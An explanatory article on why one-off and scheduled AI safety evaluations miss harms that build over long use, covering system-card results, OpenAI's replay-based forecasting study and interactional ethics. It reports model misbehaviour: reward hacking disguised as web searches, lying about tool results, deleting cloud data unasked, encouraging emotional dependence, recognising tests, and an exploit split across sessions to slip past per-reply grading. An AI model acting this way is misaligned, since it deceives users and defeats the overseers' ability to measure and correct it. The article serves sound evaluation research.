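# Limits of one-off and scheduled AI evaluations when user interaction changes over time

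## What one-off and scheduled evaluations measure

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies that build chat assistants, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), run large sets of safety evaluations before releasing a new model and use the results to help decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. In the most common kind of test, an evaluator sends the model a prompt and grades the reply. But users may talk to the model for weeks or months, during which their conversations grow, the product stores information about them, and their habits may change. Researchers disagree about how much tests of single replies reveal about this kind of use, and about what developers should add to them.

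*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the standard safety tests, but together the replies could gradually shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence. Harm that develops through repeated exchanges in this way, and may not be visible in any single reply, is usually called interaction harm.

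Suppose the student's assistant is Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results for two kinds of safety conversation. In the simpler kind, Anthropic sends single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures how often the reply gives no help with the harm. The model scored 94.67% on its own and 99.53% with the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation on its consumer site. In the other kind, Anthropic's policy experts write a persona with objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the user by writing that persona's messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

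On suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single prompts but behaved appropriately in only 60% (±14 points) of simulated conversations. With the system prompt, the figures were 100% and 94%. The two tests use different prompts and grading rules, so the gap between 99.3% and 60% does not measure the effect of a longer conversation on the model. It does show that a model can score nearly perfectly on single prompts and much lower on conversations about the same subject.

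Tests like these would have covered the student's first evening fairly well but not the ninetieth, because each test case is one conversation. Anthropic's description of the tests includes no simulated user who comes back the next day and no notes from earlier chats. The scores measure the model's behaviour, not whether a real person has come to rely on it.

### When tests run and what they contain

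Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. They usually then fix the weights, evaluate the model and release it, in that order. Anthropic takes several snapshots of a model during training and ran the safety tests above on the final one.

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs before releasing a system to users. A fixed-interval evaluation repeats a test at set intervals, such as every three months, regardless of what has happened in between. An event-triggered evaluation starts when a defined event occurs, such as a model update, a reported incident or a measured change in how people use the system. Continuous monitoring is ongoing measurement of a released system's behaviour and use.

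Those terms all describe when an evaluation is run, while "static evaluation" describes what it contains. A static evaluation scores a system's replies to fixed inputs, with no user who reacts and no history of earlier use. An evaluation's timing doesn't determine whether it is static. Anthropic's simulated conversations come before release and are not static, and a company could run a static test every week for ten years. The two are easy to confuse because most pre-deployment tests have been static.

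Much retesting follows releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came three weeks after Fable 5.1, reported the company's standard safety evaluations again. Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in simulated conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Updates to a product already in use can also prompt retesting. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to improve how it handles people in distress, and the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one of August 15. Companies also monitor models after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company keeps measuring its safety categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards accordingly.

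### What changes after release

The system itself changes, and it can do so while the weights stay exactly as they were. A language model produces a reply from whatever text the application hands it. One can write this as

reply ~ p( · | s, m, h, x; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the system prompt, m for stored information that the product has retrieved about the user, h for the earlier turns of the present session, and x for the new message. (A turn is one message or reply; a session is one sitting, which may hold many turns.) The symbol ~ means that the model draws its reply at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can yield somewhat different replies.

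When the student sends a fifth message in one evening, the application gives the model the conversation context, which consists of that message, the four before it and the replies to them. A new session the next day starts with an empty context, and nothing carries over without a memory feature. ChatGPT has had such a feature since 2024, at first as a list of saved facts. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, with a lighter version for free users. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. By 2026, ChatGPT could personalise a reply using past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected email.

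*EvalMem* (2026), a framework for diagnosing memory failures, distinguishes failures in what a memory feature stores, how it updates stored memories and when it retrieves them. A stored memory affects a reply only if the system retrieves it. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes memories that appear in the user's list but that the system never retrieves, so the user believes the assistant remembers them while it replies as though it had forgotten. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the system retrieved to determine what history a reply was based on.

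Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, distinguish adaptation within the current context, retrieval of stored information, and change to the model's weights. Only the first two operate between releases, except in systems built to learn new weights in use. They point out that memory settings, system instructions and access to information can all change what a fixed model does across sessions. For example, the system prompt alone raised Fable 5.1's self-harm figure from 60% to 94% with the same weights. This result does not show whether months of ordinary chat change a model's behaviour by a comparable amount, which is an empirical question.

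Updates replace θ or s outright. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and version 5.1 on September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) records the launch of version 5.2 on November 9. A student who started in June and took each upgrade would have talked to three models under one product name in five months.

The individual user changes too. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, mention insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years and stop maintaining the independent judgment that its developers first evaluated it against. Similarly, a student's next question to a chat assistant may partly reflect its last hundred answers. The cause of such changes is hard to identify from outside. A student who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be responding to the assistant, using it because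 of the isolation, or both.

The population of users and uses also shifts, which can happen even if no individual changes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists changes in the data a system receives, in how users respond to its outputs, and in the purposes for which people use it. If many new students join in September and ask mostly about essays, the average conversation changes even though earlier users carry on as before. Conversely, each person might rely on the assistant more with every month of use while a steady supply of beginners keeps the average flat. It therefore helps to record length of use (the time since a person began) separately from the calendar date.

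### Out of date, or without history

Critics of current testing often conflate the complaint that the results are old with the complaint that the test never contained any interaction history, meaning everything from earlier turns and sessions that can affect the next reply.

Srivastava and Sah call evidence temporally valid if it remains relevant given how fast the system and its surroundings change. They stress that evidence can become outdated even when the system stays technically the same, because users adapt and new uses appear. Results for the August 15 version of ChatGPT stopped applying to the default model on October 3. Test questions also become outdated. OpenAI built its current benchmarks from difficult real conversations after models neared the maximum score on the older ones, and it wrote new test sets on mental health and emotional reliance for the October 2025 update.

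Testing again, with fresh questions where necessary, is a sensible remedy for all of that. It does nothing about missing history, and the notation above makes the reason plain. A static test with n prompts reports the average grade

S = (1/n) Σ g(reply to xᵢ), with m and h empty.

The score's expected value depends on the weights, the system prompt, the prompts xᵢ and the grading rule g, but not on the student's three months of conversation. If an evaluator runs the same test on an unchanged model in January, April and July, the three scores will differ only by chance. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the test has probably changed. For example, Anthropic warns that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of routine changes to the evaluations.

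| What has changed since the last test | Does rerunning the same history-free prompts pick it up? |
|---|---|
| The developer has released a new model version | Yes |
| The developer has rewritten the system prompt | Yes, if the test includes the system prompt |
| People bring new kinds of request | Only if evaluators add new prompts |
| The present session has grown long | No |
| The product has stored months of information about the user | No |
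| The user relies on the assistant more than before | No |

Repeating an evaluation on a schedule keeps its evidence current but no better than it was on the first day. Replies to opening messages are thin evidence for deciding whether to leave a system with daily users for months, and collecting them again doesn't change that. Li and colleagues object to inferring that a system is safe in sustained use because a sample contained no unacceptable replies. Outdated evidence is a separate problem, since even an elaborate test with three months of simulated chat goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

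Some existing tests include a little interaction history. An evaluator can give the model a recorded conversation and grade only its next reply, but then nobody responds to what the model says. In simulated conversations, a simulated user does respond, but only for one session. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several of a user's conversations. *EvalMem* describes a similar progression among memory tests, from fixed histories to tests in which the assistant's earlier replies affect what it can draw on later. None of these approaches covers the student's case, where the person changes as well. Even OpenAI's test set on emotional reliance grades whether the model's output breaks the company's policy on unhealthy attachment, not whether anyone has become attached.

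### Where static tests do well

For many risks, the missing history matters little. Ibrahim and colleagues, who criticize static testing, accept that it identifies toxic and illegal content effectively. The harm in those cases lies in the text, so the evaluator only needs to classify the text correctly. The same is mostly true of dangerous knowledge. Usable instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous in reply to a stranger's first message or a regular user's thousandth, and a developer would rather find them before release.

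Fixed prompts also make it easy to compare models. On single harmful requests, the bare Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5. Because both models were given the same prompts, Anthropic could trace most of the gap to one area, illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. OpenAI keeps a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of them come from an attacker model that was not used to generate training data, so a good score is some evidence that the tested model can resist unfamiliar attacks.

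One-off tests can miss misuse that is spread over several requests. In ten sessions with Fable 5.1, outside testers broke the work of writing a software exploit into generic or educational pieces and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. A grader who read each reply separately would have found little to object to. Still, the serious doubts about static tests concern gradual effects such as dependence, narrowing judgment and slow persuasion. It is useful for a developer to learn from a static test that a model will not explain how to make a nerve agent.

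There are three main views on how to address the gradual effects. The first is that developers should keep the decisive tests before release and make them harder and more realistic, since that is the last chance to correct a fault before it reaches anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues would instead test whole interactions and measure their effects on people as well as what the model writes. Vadlamani and colleagues emphasise monitoring after release because they think many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only then.

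## The case for better tests before release

People can want the decisive tests to come before release without defending the tests that developers run today. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, concede that most such tests give little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. They attribute this to the prompts, and argue that a test before release could forecast behaviour after it if evaluators took their prompts from real conversations.

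Evaluators usually write or select prompts with a known failure in mind, so a failure nobody has thought of has no test. They also prefer hard prompts, which are the right tool for rare and severe failures but a poor one for estimating how common a failure will be. OpenAI warns that error rates on its Challenging Prompts, the benchmarks it built from difficult real conversations, do not represent average traffic. A model that fails 5% of those prompts might fail one ordinary message in ten thousand or one in a million, and the developer can't tell which from the score.

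Tests before release can also suggest a problem that real use does not confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August updates, reports a deliberately difficult self-harm test in which a simulated user talks to the model. The share of safe replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the new one. But when OpenAI tried the new model in online experiments, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. The company promised to investigate the disparity.

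### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their alternative Deployment Simulation. Suppose GPT-5.2 is running in ChatGPT and OpenAI is about to replace it with GPT-5.4. The method has five steps.

1. Researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
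2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as the researchers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. For each known or newly found kind, the researchers fix a set of grading instructions and count the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare.

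This partly answers the complaint that tests contain no history. If the student with the daily AI companion had sent GPT-5.2 thirty messages in an evening, the candidate model receives those messages and the replies to them, then writes the next answer.

A little notation shows what has to hold for the forecast to be right. Write P_Y(h) for how common a prefix h is in conversations with the old model Y, and q(X | h) for the probability that the new model X misbehaves in some given way when it continues h. The simulation estimates

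r(X → Y) = Σ P_Y(h) · q(X | h)

while the rate after release is

r(X) = Σ P_X(h) · q(X | h).

The results of replaying old conversations with a new model match its behavior after release if people talk to it much as they talked to the old model, and if it behaves in the replay as it would in the product.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with names and other identifying details removed. They came from four releases of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

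The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted them to the results. It registered a first set publicly on March 6, 2026. After the model's release, it improved the simulation and registered a revised set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The analyses of earlier releases were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

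A developer's simplest question is whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the Challenging Prompts on categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 such changes across three releases, and the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7.

Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test could not register a change, even though the real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 study, where the simulation got all four right and the baseline two. Counting only large changes also depends on hindsight,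 because a developer cannot know before release which rates will change substantially. Across all 27 comparisons, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and the baseline 16.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

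Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This is less impressive than it looks because some categories are a hundred times as common as others with every model, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the observed rates of GPT-5.2.

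Reusing the old rates was in fact one of the study's own baselines, and the simulation did not beat it overall. The registered test scored each forecast p against the number K of flagged replies among N by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

which is large when the forecast made the observed count improbable. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

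The following selection from the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000, includes the best and the worst forecasts.

| Category | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
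| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate of this behaviour tripled, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer who assumed no change would have had no warning of the increase. For fabricated facts, the old rate was a good guide, while the simulation's forecast was far too low. The scoring rule gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so the results for these two categories largely offset each other, and calculator hacking then counted against the simulation.

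Williams and colleagues add that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours any forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than such a forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The method therefore seems to add noise when little is changing and useful information when something is. That may be acceptable for a launch decision, because a forecast of no change can never reveal a new problem, but developers who act on the simulation's warnings will have to accept some false alarms.

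Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their inputs after seeing the outcomes. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline, and the other was a copying error in the old rate for fabricated facts. Correcting them made the team's method look worse. The p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team states that this result no longer counts as confirmatory.

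### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what its developers intended. GPT-5.1 would use its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a web search. A user could easily mistake such an answer for one based on sources. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

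The best single argument for the method is that it found calculator hacking, which nobody had thought to test for before GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 and ran the automated audit, the audit found the behaviour, so it would have come to light before release. As the researchers acknowledge, this is one case and a fairly common behaviour, but it shows that the method can find a failure missing from a fixed list of known ones.

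The forecast of how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4 was the worst of the study: 1.7 per 100,000 replies against 35.2 observed, an error of a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

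The first factor measures how much the change in conversations mattered, because only the conversations differ. The second measures how faithfully the replay reproduced the product, because the setting differs while the model and the kind of conversation stay the same.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the second factor. With a perfect reproduction of the product, the biggest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a sampling system that differed from the one serving real users, and they have since changed it. This engineering fault, of a kind a company can repair, caused more error than the change in conversations after a model's release, which critics of pre-release testing stress.

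Later releases give some support to this optimism. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the method used before GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations reproduced the real rates with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, to cancel errors common to both. It forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. The method's main advantage is that its forecasts can be checked, but OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

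Replay is hardest when the model works with tools, as a coding agent does. A single task may involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools instead. This simulator can use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections. When the simulator had none of these aids, a judge model picked the simulated run as the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When it had all of them, the figure was 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell the difference.

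Using the same approach, OpenAI expected more severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol in internal coding work, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use then found increases similar in size to those expected. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 severe flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

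### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, it may behave better in the test than it does with users. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalls first seeing this arise unprompted in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remarked in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases that the situation might be a test. The signs were much stronger in OpenAI's o3. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

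Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and with GPT-5.2 they did. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% for real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% for simulated deployment. The clues in conventional tests were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

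The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The low rate in simulated conversations is probably the method's clearest advantage, and it matters for long interactions as well as short ones. If a test author invents a story about a student who has grown attached to an assistant, a model may treat it as artificial. Replaying a conversation with a real student avoids this problem.

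The advantage has narrowed for tool-heavy work with newer models. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that tool errors and unexpected file changes can trigger these signs in real use as well as in simulation.

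OpenAI checked whether awareness of being evaluated explained Astra's good result by dropping every task on which either model showed signs of it. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Replay also compares well with purpose-built tests. In deception tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

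### What a single replayed reply leaves out

The candidate model writes only one reply in each simulated conversation, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose the new model is slightly more flattering than the old one. In real use, the student might respond to the flattery by confiding more, the model might go along with that, and by the fortieth message the conversation could be somewhere the old model would never have taken it. The simulation contains few such conversations because its prefixes come from P_Y, not P_X.

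The error decomposition offers some reassurance on this point, since its first factor includes this effect and accounted for an error of no more than about 2.5 in any category. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were closely related models from the same company, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about step changes in what a model can do. They also measured the outcomes for GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after release, so a change in users that takes three months to develop would not yet have appeared unless it had begun with an earlier model.

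Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. They give no figures, but the result is some evidence against the assumption that longer simulations must forecast better. However, it concerns the average rate of misbehaviour over all traffic, and gradual effects could be serious for some people without changing that average much. If 1% of replies go to people who have come to rely heavily on the assistant, and the model misbehaves three times as often with them, the overall rate rises by only 2%, which a method with a typical error of 50% cannot detect.

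The forecast did badly on emotional reliance, the category closest to the critics' worries, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity. It predicted a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, below the old model's observed rate, and the outcome was 32.1. The forecast for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs was also too low, at 3.1 against 5.2. Imperfect replay must account for at least some of the error on emotional reliance, because changed conversations alone could not have produced an error of a factor of 3. The result therefore doesn't prove that accumulated history makes the method fail. But a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the rate of replies encouraging dependence to stay stable, and it was two and a half times the old model's rate.

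Like the graders for OpenAI's test set on emotional reliance, these graders judge only text, in this case the final reply. The study does not measure whether users became dependent, lonelier or worse at making decisions. Its 20 categories do not include sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), although the same procedure could estimate how often individual replies are sycophantic. The same graders judge replies before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate if they miss a problem both times.

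The researchers also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from developers' own applications, and conversations with attached files. They studied only Thinking models, whereas OpenAI ran the safety tests in its August 2026 system card at the lowest reasoning settings because those cover the vast majority of use. They also did not break the results down by length of use or by what the product had stored about the user, so the study cannot show whether forecasts are worse for regular users than for newcomers.

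Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical sample. OpenAI estimates that the rarest failures its experiments could detect occur in about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million, which is why the company keeps its adversarial tests.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments confound the comparison. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent traffic, which should help a forecast made at launch but cannot ensure that it holds for the following six months.

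### Forecasting from public conversations

Only the developer has the private logs, so a government institute or university group that wants to know how a model will behave in use normally has to write its own prompts, with all the weaknesses described above. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether old public conversations can replace private ones. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats.

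When Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to roughly 100,000 public conversations, the rates of misbehaviour resembled those in private traffic. There was little reason to expect this, since the conversations were two to three years old and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. About 67% of the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a lone greeting. In the main study's version of the test, with three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public data also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking occurred at a rate similar to that in real use.

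A model's chain of reasoning helps a grader recognise deception, but outsiders usually cannot see it. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories modestly, from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

With public conversations, an evaluator can also test models from competing companies on the same realistic prompts, even though those companies cannot share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios over several turns, and the two rankings of these models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do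 not know which is right. Ordinary chats may show how a model behaves when the stakes are high or, more cautiously, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts and poor handling of uncertainty.

The public forecasts fail where use has changed most since 2023. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to tool use and long tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They want laboratories to help build newer public collections that include, with users' consent, long conversations and use over many sessions.

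## The case for testing whole interactions instead of single replies

A newer collection of long conversations, of the kind Sheahan and Carroll want, would still contain only what people and models wrote. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that evaluations of interaction harms should also measure how the interaction affected the person.

### Interactional ethics and three criticisms

The ethical idea behind the proposal comes from *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024). Developers commonly judge each reply by whether its content is helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts and colleagues would also judge how a system treats a person over an interaction or a continuing relationship, an approach known as interactional ethics. "Well done!" is harmless by itself but sounds sarcastic from a fitness app that has just counted zero steps.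 Other harms develop over a series of interactions. A user may shrug off an assistant's careless remark once but feel belittled when the assistant repeats it after several corrections.

Ibrahim and colleagues make three criticisms of AI testing, one of which is that most tests are static. Such tests can miss small effects that add up over many replies. For example, a manager who reads slightly biased assessments of job applicants for a year may start to judge applicants the same way. Warmth that is harmless in one reply can lead to attachment over a hundred, and some model behaviours appear only after several turns.

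Ibrahim and colleagues also object that tests assume one universal user. Researchers or paid crowdworkers write a standard set of prompts, and the resulting score is supposed to hold for everybody. But the paper cites research that found models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seems to be asking, and give more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English.

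The remaining criticism is about validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures. The concern is how models affect people, but the tests grade what models write. Finding manipulative language in a reply, for example, does not show that the reply changed anyone's decision.

A developer can address one of these criticisms without addressing the others. Testing single prompts in several dialects would partly address the criticism about the universal user. Anthropic's simulated conversations are not static, but Anthropic still grades only text. Ibrahim and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an interactive evaluation must capture both how the model adapts over an exchange and how this affects users. A study in which participants each judge a single reply is static by their definition. An automated simulation can count as interactive if researchers have checked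 its results against real people.

### Three principles and a worked example

Their first principle is to design scenarios around why people use a system and how they work with it. People may misuse the system deliberately, or use it in ordinary ways that harm themselves or someone else, such as an applicant whom a manager rejects on its biased advice. Ways of working with it range from handing over a whole task to having an open-ended conversation. An evaluator would look for lost skill in a student who has the assistant write essays, and for attachment in one who chats with it at midnight.

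The second principle is to measure human impact, including changes in users' beliefs and mood, changes in their behaviour during and after use, and the quality of what they produce with the model. Questionnaires can cover some of this. Evaluators can also record actions, such as how often users revise a draft, whether they follow advice and what they disclose about themselves.

The third is to choose a form of human participation that suits the question. Logs of real use are realistic and plentiful, but companies keep them private, and researchers can seldom use them to establish causes. Controlled studies can establish causes, but they are expensive and their conditions are artificial. Simulated users allow tests that would be unethical with volunteers, though they may portray some groups inaccurately.

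Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using a causal trace to decide what to vary and measure. A causal trace is a hypothesis about each step from a property of the model to an outcome for the user. Here is one for the student with the AI companion.

| Step | Hypothesis | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Model property | Training on user ratings has favoured agreeable replies | Compare versions trained with and without those ratings |
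| Model behaviour | The model takes the student's side in quarrels with friends | Describe the same quarrel from each side and compare replies |
| Immediate effect | The student feels understood and brings the next quarrel too | Survey the student after sessions and count return visits |
| Changed perception | Friends seem less understanding by comparison | Repeat a questionnaire about friendships over several weeks |
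| Changed behaviour | The student stops confiding in friends | Ask how often the student discusses problems with them |
| Outcome | The student is lonelier | Compare loneliness scores with those of students using a less agreeable version |

A static test can check the first two steps, probably better than a long study could, but testing the other four requires human participants. The chain can also break at any point. The student might feel understood, calm down and ring the friend, in which case the same model behaviour has helped. An evaluator who sees only that the model takes sides can't tell whether it helped or harmed the student. Li and colleagues add that measures from different steps are not interchangeable, because repeated endorsement is a system behaviour, more frequent advice-seeking is a change in use, and lower satisfaction with friends is an outcome.

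### Why gradual harm gets less attention

Few developers test these steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call trajectory neglect, in which people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They use "trajectory" to include the order and timing of exchanges, the system's adaptations and the changes in the person.

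Gradual harm, such as a student's shrinking patience with other points of view, is hard to notice because it leaves no record that anyone can copy and inspect, as a dangerous answer does. It is also hard to attribute, because the student's existing worries and friendships affect the result too. Measuring it is hard because evaluators must choose an outcome, a baseline and a period. An average can hide a badly affected minority, while searching many subgroups will produce some false alarms. Organisations add to these difficulties by favouring problems that a team can reproduce and fix.

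This is a good explanation of why evidence might be missing. As Li and colleagues say, the difficulty of measuring the risk does not show that it is absent, but it is not evidence that the risk is present either.

A test that includes earlier turns can still neglect the interaction as a whole. Li and colleagues also object to tests that include several turns but grade only the last answer, as OpenAI's replay does. Timing can matter as well as length. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the first user may be exploring a subject, while the second may have a lasting problem.

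Li and colleagues draw on social media because researchers have studied repeated, personalised exposure there for longer. Each post in a feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole keeps showing a narrow range of views. Among the work they cite, Brady and colleagues found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later. According to the broader theory of reinforcing spirals, people choose content that fits their views, the content then affects those views, and the new views guide their next choice.

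These findings have limits, most of which Li and colleagues point out. The outrage study measured what people posted, which may differ from how angry they felt. Clusters of like-minded users do not always radicalise their members. Beyens and colleagues found that social media use correlated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents and worse in others, with little or no correlation in the rest. These correlations do not show that social media use caused the differences. The research suggests what to look for in chatbots but does not establish that chatbots have the same effects.

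Li and colleagues hypothesize that an assistant might influence people more tightly than a feed does. An assistant composes each reply for one person, learns from what that person explains as well as what they click, may remember it in later conversations, and gives advice on work, love and shopping. The same features could also help an assistant correct a bad pattern when the user objects.

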